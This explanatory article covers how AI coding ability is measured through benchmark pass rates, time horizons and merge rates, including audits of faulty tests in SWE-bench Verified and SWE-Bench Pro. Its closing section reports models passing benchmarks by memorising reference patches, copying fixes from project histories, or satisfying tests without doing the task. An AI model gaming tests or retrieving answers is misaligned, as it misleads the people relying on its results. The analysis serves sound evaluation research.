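# How benchmark, time-horizon and merge-rate data measure AI coding ability

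## What do benchmarks, time horizons and merge rates each count as success?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write and edit code, and most judgements of how well they do it are based on three measures. A pass rate is the share of tasks in a fixed collection, called a benchmark, on which a model's code passes automated checks. A time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which researchers predict a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. A merge rate is the share of a model's proposed code changes that people accept into a real project, or say they would accept.

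Benchmarks, time horizons and merge rates define success differently, so the same piece of code can pass by one measure and fail by another. All three definitions are based on parts of the ordinary process by which a change gets into a software project, so this section starts with that process.

### From issue to merge

Software teams keep a project's code and its change history in a repository. The website GitHub hosts many repositories, and much of the code there is open source, which means that anyone may read it and suggest improvements. Work often starts with an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. Someone who wants to deal with the issue edits a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request. GitHub defines pull requests as "proposals to merge code changes into a project", and the changes don't enter the main code until someone accepts them.

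Automated checks then run on the new code. Many are tests, small programs that call part of the software and compare the result with the right answer. Others confirm that the project still builds, or scan it for security holes. People also review the change. According to GitHub, they can comment on particular lines and the author responds by updating the pull request, so a change may go through several versions before anyone accepts it. Many projects require some of these steps. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* gives two common conditions: an approving review from another collaborator and a pass on every required check. The merge button stays disabled until the pull request meets them.

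Merging a pull request means accepting it into the project's main code. The project's maintainers have the authority to do this, and they can also close a pull request without merging it or leave it open.

Take an invented project, a Python library called Almanac that does arithmetic with dates. A user opens an issue: when a program asks Almanac for the date one month after 31 January, it crashes, because there is no 31 February. A volunteer who knows the code opens a pull request that makes the library fall back to the last day of the shorter month, so that the answer for 2024 is 29 February. She adds two tests, one for a leap year and one for an ordinary year. The automated checks pass, a maintainer asks her to reword a comment, she does, and he merges the change. Her code is now what researchers call the reference patch, the human-written change that actually fixed the issue. (A patch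 is a file that lists which lines of code to alter.)

### Agents and scaffolds

Suppose an AI gets the same issue. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test. The software that lets it do these things is called a scaffold. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a scaffold as providing the model with tools and managing the loop of interaction. The model writes a command, say to search Almanac's files for the function that adds months. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output. The model reads it and writes another command, perhaps to edit a line or run the existing tests. This continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time or text.

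A model working through many steps in this way is an agent. Programmers use scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex every day, while researchers often build simpler ones for their tests. A score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together, and changing the scaffold can change the score even when the model stays the same. Early benchmark results did not come from agents. In *SWE-bench*, which introduced what became the best-known benchmark of this kind, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a search program to pick out files that seemed relevant, pasted them into the model's input, and asked for a patch in one go.

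### The fix as a benchmark task

SWE-bench consists of cases much like Almanac's. Jimenez and colleagues gathered pull requests that maintainers had already merged, kept those that resolved an issue and came with tests, and restored each repository to its state before the fix. The model gets the issue and the old code. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that a maintainer would have had the same information at that point. The model does not see the merged patch or the tests that will grade its work, which *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a paper on an agent for software repair, calls a "hidden test suite".

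Suppose the agent writes a patch after four minutes. The graders' software applies the patch to the old code and runs the hidden tests. These are the volunteer's two new tests, which failed before the fix, and older tests that check the rest of the library. The task counts as resolved if every test passes and unresolved if any fails, however close the agent came. The pass rate is the percentage of tasks resolved. Nobody has to read the agent's code, so the method is easy to repeat, and the result depends entirely on the tests.

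### The fix as a measure of length

A time-horizon study keeps the automatic grading and also times people on the tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had skilled professionals attempt most of their tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. Some tasks had a graded score, such as how much faster a program runs, instead of a pass or fail. For these, the researchers set a threshold at human performance and counted anything above it as success.

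To time the Almanac fix, the researchers might hire several programmers who have never seen the library. If they typically need 40 minutes, most of it spent learning their way around the library, the fix counts as a 40-minute task. The agent then attempts it several times and passes, say, four times out of six. The researchers combine these results with results from other tasks, which range from a few seconds to many hours, and fit a curve to find the task length at which the agent's predicted success rate falls to 50%. That length is the agent's time horizon, and the Almanac fix is one of the data points used to estimate it.

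The time horizon doesn't count the four minutes the agent took. A two-hour time horizon describes how hard a task is for a human, though people often take it to mean that an AI can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The hours also depend on which human does the task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors were far slower than maintainers at the same fixes, and the maintainer of Almanac, who wrote half the library, might need only five minutes where the contractors needed 40. METR suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project.

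Unlike a pass rate, a time horizon reflects how long the tasks take humans. If one agent solves half the tasks on a benchmark of ten-minute fixes and another solves half the tasks on a benchmark of five-hour projects, their pass rates are identical, but their time horizons would be around ten minutes and around five hours.

### The fix as a pull request

For a merge rate, a person decides. Researchers get these decisions in two quite different ways.

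One way to measure merge rates is to ask maintainers to review patches as part of a study. METR (2026) did this with patches that agents wrote for SWE-bench tasks, asking maintainers of those projects whether they would accept each patch or request changes. Their decisions were hypothetical, since the real issues had been closed long before. The agents had one attempt at each task and could not respond to reviewers' comments, whereas human contributors can usually revise and try again.

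The other way to measure merge rates is to count how many agent pull requests are merged on GitHub, where agents now open them in large numbers. These are real merge decisions made under uncontrolled conditions. A maintainer may ask for corrections, the agent or its user may make them, and a person may rewrite part of the change before it is merged. A merge can therefore reflect the joint work of an agent and one or more people.

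Merge rates also depend on which pull requests a study counts, even when the code is the same. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) sorts agents' pull requests into merged, closed without a merge, and still open, and reports the merged ones as a share of the total. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counts only pull requests that were merged or rejected, in repositories with at least 500 GitHub stars, and only if a human commented on them. Suppose agents open ten pull requests at Almanac, of which six are merged, two are rejected and two are still open. The merge rate is 60% if all ten count, and 75% if only the eight with a decision do. If two of the merged pull requests had no human comments but both rejected ones did, the second study's rule gives four out of six, or 67%.

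| Measure | Unit counted | Who or what judges | Denominator | May humans help along the way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark pass rate | One task, such as an issue to fix | Hidden tests | All tasks in the benchmark | No |
| Time horizon | One attempt at a task with a known human time | Automatic scoring | No single one: success rates across task lengths feed a curve | No; people do the same tasks separately, to supply the times |
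| Merge rate in a staged review | One patch | A maintainer, hypothetically | All patches in the study, or only those that passed the tests | No, in METR's study |
| Merge rate on GitHub | One pull request | Whoever may merge into that project | All pull requests, or only closed ones, often with further filters | Yes |

### How one change gets different verdicts

In the Almanac example, the agent's patch returns 29 February for 2024 and 28 February for 2023, and the older tests still pass. It therefore counts as a success both on the benchmark and in a time-horizon study. But the maintainer requests changes, because the patch adds its own table of month lengths and leap-year rule when Almanac already has a function that gives the last day of any month. Merging it would mean keeping two copies of the same logic consistent.

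METR's reviewers could file a rejection like this under code quality. The other main reasons on their form were more serious, and the Almanac fix could run into either of them with every hidden test still passing:

- The patch might not fully solve the problem. If the agent's correction runs only when a program adds months, then subtracting one month from 31 March still crashes, and neither of the volunteer's tests tries subtraction.
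- The patch might break other code. Suppose the agent altered a shared function so that it quietly turns any impossible date into the nearest possible one. A different part of Almanac relied on the old error to catch typing mistakes, and it now accepts 31 February from a user without complaint.

A benchmark can also reject a fix that a maintainer would accept. The volunteer's patch might have printed a short warning whenever it adjusted a date, and one of her tests might have checked for the exact words, even though the warning wasn't mentioned in the issue. An agent that returned the right date silently would then fail the benchmark with a fix that the maintainer would gladly have taken. METR calls this a false negative of the automated grader.

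On GitHub, a pull request can be rejected for reasons unrelated to its code. A maintainer may close an agent's pull request as a duplicate because someone else has already fixed the bug, or may start a review and never finish it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), summarising earlier research on rejected agent pull requests, lists abandonment by reviewers and duplication among the main reasons for rejection, along with failing builds and tests. A merge rate can therefore count a faultless patch as a failure. It can also count a pull request as a success when the first version was poor, if the maintainer explains what is wrong and a later version is good enough to merge.

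### Ability, usefulness and output

People may want to know three separate things about a coding agent. The first is what it can do under test conditions, with a given task, a given scaffold and no help. Pass rates and time horizons measure this directly. The second is how useful it is to a developer, which depends on what the developer must do before and after the agent's part. The third is how much it increases or improves the software that is finally produced.

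A staged merge rate measures something between ability and usefulness. It applies a standard closer to a working project's than hidden tests do, but the agent still works alone. A rejection shows that the patch, as submitted, would have left the maintainer with more to do. METR does not conclude that the agent was incapable of writing acceptable code, because its agents had a single attempt and no feedback, and better instructions or a round of comments might have been enough.

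Measuring how useful an agent is requires counting the time people spend working with it. In a note for METR (2026) on the limits of time horizons, one of the researchers behind the measure explained that converting a time horizon into a speed-up requires knowing how long a person spends writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and writing code by hand. If Almanac's maintainer takes three minutes to describe the bug to the agent, waits four, and spends eight reading and tidying the patch, he has spent 15 minutes on a fix he could have written in five. If the agent does equally well for a newcomer who would have needed 40 minutes, and she spends the same 15, she saves 25.

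A 50% time horizon of an hour does not mean that a developer can hand over every task shorter than an hour. According to the same note, some work requires a success rate of 98% or more, where failures are costly and hard to spot. The time horizons METR had published by then were also based on tasks with no human interaction, so they don't measure how well an agent takes correction, which is a large part of what a developer wants from it.

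Output is a further step away. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's own researchers use coding agents, distinguishes the inputs to research, such as agents and computing power, from the process that uses them and from the results. Software projects can be divided the same way, and a gain at one stage may not carry over to the next. Suppose Almanac used to receive and merge five good pull requests a week, and agents now send it 20 good ones, but the maintainer may have time to review and merge only six. The project's merge rate would then drop from 100% to 30% while its users got one more fix a week, and the agents' pass rate on a benchmark would reflect neither change.

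## How is a benchmark score produced, and do its tests judge code correctly?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and for the next year and a half AI developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched a model. A score of 80% means that an agent's code passed the hidden tests on 400 of the 500 tasks. The number of issues the agent actually resolved may differ, because some of the tests are faulty. In 2026, reviewers found many faulty tests in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as its replacement.

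### From 90,000 pull requests to 500 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues began the original SWE-bench with about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and came with tests, then ran each one's tests on the code before and after the fix. At least one test had to fail before the fix and pass after it. They also dropped cases where the software would not install or run, leaving 2,294 tasks.

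Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it, like the volunteer's two new tests at Almanac, the invented date library. Pass-to-pass tests, like Almanac's older ones, pass both times. The typical SWE-bench task has about 50 pass-to-pass tests, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so a single test often determines whether the agent is judged to have fixed the problem.

Many of the 2,294 tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The hidden test requires the function to warn users, in specific wording, that the setting is deprecated. The developers arrived at that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent never sees.

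To remove tasks like this, OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to fail a valid solution. OpenAI excluded a task if any of the three gave it a rating of 2 or more. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI excluded 68.3% in total. From the rest, it kept as many of the longer tasks as possible and drew the others at random to reach 500. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that OpenAI had mostly removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

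### What happens in one attempt

The agent works in a container, a sealed-off environment where the benchmark's builders have already installed the project and the software it needs. The agent gets the text of the issue and the codebase. In the original SWE-bench, issues average about 195 words, and codebases average 3,010 files and 438,000 lines. When the agent submits its work, the grading software turns its edits into a patch, applies it and runs both groups of tests, giving no partial credit.

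A patch can also fail before any test runs, because the software cannot apply it if its line references don't match the code. This was common when models had to write a patch in one go. Jimenez and colleagues found that the patches of Claude 2, their best model in 2023, could be applied in only 43% of tasks, and the model resolved just under 2% of all tasks. Agents mostly avoid this problem because they edit the files directly.

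### What the tasks exercise

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that 87% of the 500 tasks are bug fixes. Another 9% are feature requests, and 4% involve refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Most are small. OpenAI's annotators had estimated how long each would take an experienced engineer who knew the code:

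| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed in the reference patch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | – |

These estimates may be too low. METR had engineers attempt four tasks from the shortest group, and the tasks took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the whole table.

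Because these fixes are so short, much of the work is finding where to make them. The agent has to search a large codebase, understand how the relevant parts fit together, use its tools properly, and make a small change without breaking anything else. It rarely has to design a system or ask a user what a vague request means, because of how the tasks were chosen. Jimenez and colleagues used pull requests that came with their own tests, which tend to be small and self-contained, and OpenAI's annotators then removed the unclear issues.

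The tasks also come from a narrow group of projects. Nearly half are from Django, and more than 80% are from the five largest projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Models have probably seen all these projects in training, so they may do worse on a company's private code of the same complexity. Brand and Denain concluded that very high scores would be strong evidence that models can independently fix small to medium issues in Python projects, which is much less than software engineering as a whole.

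### How much of a score is chance?

The 500 tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks that the builders could have used, and another 500 would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much difference to expect:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the width of that range would take four times as many tasks.

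Comparing two agents needs a different calculation. Suppose agent A scores 80% and agent B scores 76% on the same 500 tasks. The tasks that both solved or both failed don't show which agent is better. If A solved 40 tasks that B failed, and B solved 20 that A failed, the standard error of the gap is √(60 − 20²/500)/500, or about 1.5 points. The 95% range is then 3 points either way, so A is probably the better agent. If each agent had instead attempted its own random sample of 500 tasks, the range would be about 5 points either way, and a gap of 4 points could easily be luck. Leaderboards usually show only the total scores, so readers can't do the same-task calculation.

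The formula treats the tasks as independent, which is doubtful because nearly half come from Django, and an agent that knows Django well has an advantage on all of those. It also treats every test result as correct, so the range doesn't include errors from faulty tests.

### Scaffolds, attempts and budgets

The same model can get very different scores with different scaffolds. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from the original benchmark. In more recent cases given by Brand and Denain, Claude 3.7 went from 62.3% to 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified with a custom scaffold, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% in Epoch AI's own runs, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. In Epoch AI's runs, some models often failed to call the scaffold's tools correctly, and those tasks counted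 as failures even if the model could have fixed the bug.

Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026 and runs 484 of the 500 tasks, according to its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. A rise between its older and newer scores may therefore come partly from the new scaffold.

A score also depends on how many attempts the agent gets at each task. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. Real gains are usually smaller, because agents tend to fail the same tasks again. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four on a benchmark that tests working out what a compiled program does. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, four independent attempts would have raised its score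 to about 96%.

If a task counts as solved when any of several attempts passes, users can't reproduce the result, because they have no hidden tests to identify the passing attempt. Some scaffolds use a fairer but more expensive method, generating several patches and choosing one to submit without seeing the hidden tests. Brand and Denain prefer the score from a single run, known as pass@1, because they consider it the closest to what people get from a coding tool.

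Budgets can change which model scores higher. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) limited some of their tests to 50 turns (a turn is one round of action and response) and $2 per task. Under those limits, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 25.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6%. The benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists the same two models at 41.8% and 42.7% with 250 turns and no limit on cost. Many of the capped runs produced nothing to grade. In 56% of the Sonnet 4 failures that Deng and colleagues analysed, the agent never submitted a patch.

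Even runs with the same stated limits can produce different scores. An early version of Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard gave GPT-5 36.3% with 250 turns and no cost limit, about 5 points below the later figure, though Scale AI described these as initial results that might change.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its rise from 23.3% to 80.3%

Deng and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro as a harder and more varied benchmark. They pointed out that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines. They left out such small edits, and the reference patches in SWE-Bench Pro average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The tasks cover Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go, and include many new features as well as bug fixes.

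SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Scale AI published 731 of them, and most quoted scores come from this public set. It holds back 858 more to check later whether models have improved more on the public tasks than on the unpublished ones. The remaining 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups. The projects behind the public and held-back tasks use copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected these licences to discourage AI companies from training on the code.

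They also changed what the agent is told. Each task is built from two consecutive saved versions of a project, the second of which contains the fix or feature. People then wrote an issue-style description, a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions that the hidden tests would call. In one task, the agent has to make Open Library, an online catalogue of books, look up missing details in Google Books. The requirements give the new function's name, `stage_from_google_books`, and specify that if Google returns several matches for one book, the program must log a warning and skip the book.

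Without the requirements and names, GPT-5's score under the tighter limits fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to correct solutions that failed because they didn't match what the tests expected. That is probably part of the cause, but the requirements also settle many design questions, which makes the agent's job easier, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A SWE-Bench Pro score mostly measures how well an agent carries out a detailed specification.

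When Scale AI launched the benchmark in 2025, the highest score on the public set was 23.3%. Eight months later, in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, at 80.3%. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed it alongside Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2%, GPT-5.5 at 58.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.2%.

The first and last scores in this rise were measured under different conditions. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at a medium reasoning setting, with limits of 50 turns and $2. The same model scored 41.8% at its high setting with looser limits. Starting from 41.8%, the rise is 38.5 points instead of 57, still more than ten times the sampling error of either score. Scaffolds may explain some of the remaining rise, since developers choose their own when they report results.

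Scores are lower when the set-ups are more uniform. The highest score on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1, but the leaderboard did not include Claude Fable 5. Morph, a software vendor that tracks these results, noted in October 2026 that three different figures could each be called the best SWE-Bench Pro score: the 61.5%, a developer-reported 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 51.5% on the startups' private code.

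### OpenAI's audit of the public tasks

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines the 731 public tasks. An automated filter first compared each task's instructions with its tests and with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these 286 reviewed in two separate ways.

In the first review, AI agents investigated each flagged task. They could read the project's code, run the tests and study why models had failed. They needed the code because an instruction that seems vague on its own may be clear from the rest of the project. The agents repeated the investigation several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found that 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) were broken.

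In the second review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the reference patch before looking at the automated analysis. If they disagreed or were unsure, the task went to a further review. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

Most of the faults were of four kinds:

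- **Overly strict tests** require details that the instructions never mention, so correct code can fail.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out something that the tests check and that the agent could not reasonably work out.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

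The engineers' and agents' judgements about the kind of fault overlapped in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often found several faults in one task. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

These findings cover only the tasks that the filter flagged. OpenAI doesn't report a similar check of the other 445, so more tasks could be broken, particularly ones whose weak tests let wrong code pass without any sign of a problem.

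Five months earlier, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had advised other developers to report SWE-Bench Pro scores. OpenAI now withdrew that advice and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. In September 2026, Scale AI released a second version of the benchmark, which Morph describes as a validated public set of 642 tasks.

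### How can a model pass so many broken tasks?

An 80.3% score on 731 tasks is about 587 solved tasks. By the first review only 531 tasks were sound, and by the engineers' only 482. Even if Claude Fable 5 solved every sound task, it must also have passed some broken ones:

| | Review by agents and a researcher | Review by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
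| Score from solving every sound task and no others | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Fewest broken tasks that an 80.3% score can include | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault was low-coverage tests | about 30 | about 69 |

These are minimums. If the model solved 90% of the sound tasks, it passed about 109 broken ones by the first count, or 153 by the second.

A model can pass "broken" tasks without having memorised the answers. A broken task isn't necessarily impossible, and weak tests make a task easier to pass. Suppose the volunteer at Almanac had tested only that adding a month to 31 January no longer crashes. An agent's code could then return 1 March, or no date at all, and still pass, even if the agent had never seen her solution.

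Low-coverage tests can't explain all of the model's broken passes, though. Even if the model passed every task in the last row of the table, at least 26 of its broken passes by the first count, or 36 by the second, were on tasks with a different main fault. Some of those tasks may also have had weak tests. Others may have had strict tests that the model satisfied by making the same choices as the original developers, such as naming a new function the way the project names its other functions. The model could also have passed by remembering the reference patch. We can't tell from the totals alone which of these happened.

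Strict tests and missing or misleading instructions lower scores because correct code fails, while weak tests raise them because incomplete code passes. Suppose that 40 of the 587 passes were incomplete fixes and 60 of the 144 failures were correct ones. The model would then have solved 607 tasks, or 83%, and its published score would be too low. If instead 60 passes were incomplete and 40 failures were correct, it would have solved 567, or 77.6%, and its published score would be too high. OpenAI's audit counts faulty tasks, not wrongly graded patches, so it doesn't show whether the published 80.3% is too high or too low.

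### Wrong code that passes

To find out how often wrong code passes, researchers have to write better tests and regrade the same patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified in *SWE-ABS*. They first had a language model write extra tests for the code that each reference patch affects. The model then wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed the original tests, and added tests to catch them. To avoid making the tests too strict, the researchers also looked for altered patches that behaved just like the reference patch, and loosened any new test that these failed.

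Researchers strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. They then collected 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the new ones. The top agent lost 83 tasks, which lowered its score from 78.8% to 62.2% and moved it from first place to fifth.

One of their examples is a Django issue about the code that starts a PostgreSQL client and passes it a password through an environment variable, whose value must be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test uses only a password that is already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion. Those patches would fail if someone's settings held the password as a number.

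It is debatable whether those 25 patches are wrong. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and a developer might reasonably expect a password to be text. Three language models also decided, by majority vote, which altered patches were equivalent to the reference patch. Some of the 2,184 rejections may therefore rest on requirements that weren't in the issue, so the 19.8% is better treated as an estimate than as an exact measure of wrong fixes. The results still show that a ranking can depend on how thorough the tests are.

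SWE-Bench Pro has harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but its tests were no better. Yu and colleagues were able to strengthen the tests in a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks about as often as they could for SWE-bench Verified.

### Correct code that fails

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, from February 2026, looked for the opposite mistake. The company took 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. A further team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults:

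- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task asks for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type information in its diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A solution that calls the function something else fails before the tests can examine what it does.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the issue did not request. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three separate issues, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.
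- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, the audit was suited to finding tests that were too strict but could easily miss ones that were too weak.

Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents could solve, judged 14 of those 40 invalid, and applied that rate to other hard tasks. OpenAI had more people review more tasks and found a higher rate of faults, so its figure of at least 16% is better supported.

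If all 82 tasks were impossible for an agent that had never seen the solutions, it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. With scores that close to the limit, a further gain of one or two points might come from better coding, lucky guesses about what the tests required, or memorised solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

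### What developers report in late 2026

The leading developers no longer include SWE-bench in their main results tables. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's table for its newest general-access model has two coding benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. OpenAI's September 2026 table for GPT-6 Astra includes DeepSWE and an older version of FrontierCode, as well as Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work through a command line. The AI company Cognition makes FrontierCode, which The Decoder describes as a test of demanding coding tasks under production standards.

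| Benchmark | Scores | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 49.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% | Anthropic |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Claude Fable 5.2 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 62.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2% | Anthropic |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra 57.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 55.8%, Claude Opus 5 52.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 19.1% | OpenAI |
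| DeepSWE v1.1 | GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8%, Claude Opus 5 73.7%, Claude Fable 5.1 67.4% | OpenAI |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Claude Opus 5 53.4%, GPT-6 Astra 53.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 43.6% | OpenAI |

How models compare depends heavily on the benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash is almost level with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE but scores only a third as high on Terminal-Bench. The same model's score can also change between versions of a benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1 and 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0.

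The settings behind these scores also favour the models. OpenAI reports each model's highest score across all effort levels, and Anthropic generally uses the highest effort level available. For FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra a message asking for clean, mergeable code that follows the project's conventions. OpenAI based the message on similar instructions in its own coding tool and did not tune it for the benchmark, but users who leave out such instructions may get worse results.

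OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Sol scored within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost per task, with both models at their maximum reasoning settings. A table of pass rates alone would show the two as nearly equal and omit the difference in cost.

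## Can a model score well by remembering answers or gaming the grader?

Claude Fable 5 may have passed some of SWE-Bench Pro's broken tasks because it had seen the answers in training or looked them up during the test. Most coding benchmarks reuse problems that programmers have already solved in public, so the fixes can end up in training data, and any agent with internet access can look them up.

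Suppose Almanac's date fix becomes a benchmark task. There are four ways for a model to get a pass that it doesn't fully deserve:

- It read the volunteer's merged fix during training and reproduces it.
- It doesn't remember the fix, but it read so much of Almanac's code in training that it can guess which file to change and how.
- It finds the fix during the test, for instance on the project's public page.
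- It gets the hidden tests to pass without correcting the date arithmetic.

Remembering the fix and knowing the project are both effects of contamination. Knowing the project is less serious because it would also help the model with real work on Almanac, though not with a company's private code. Retrieval means finding the fix during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination". Many researchers count both retrieval and passing the tests without doing the task as reward hacking.

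### What can models recall?

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data, but few developers publish it. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites an earlier search that found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the training data of StarCoder, an open model. For most other models, researchers have to look for signs of contamination in the model's answers.

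In February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 could see each task's description, tests and reference patch, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. After every turn, a judge model labelled how much information the answer contained beyond what GPT-5 had supplied. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

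All three models reproduced a reference patch or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the fix to a username-checking rule, with the correct line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and quoted the comment above it word for word. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so these examples show that contamination exists but not how common it is.

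In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to count the tasks that models remember. They showed models each issue a piece at a time and had experts check the answers for details that the models hadn't been given. Every model produced such details for more than 65% of tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or the tests for more than 18%. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of memorization, because the 65% figure includes naming the right file or function, which a model might work out from part of the issue.

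In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the code just before each place that the reference patch changes, with no issue description, and asked them to continue it. The continuation exactly matched at least one of the changed passages in 11.7% of tasks for o3-mini and 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. But many of these fixes are only a line or two long, and a good programmer could guess some of them. The researchers ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no match rate on unseen code for comparison.

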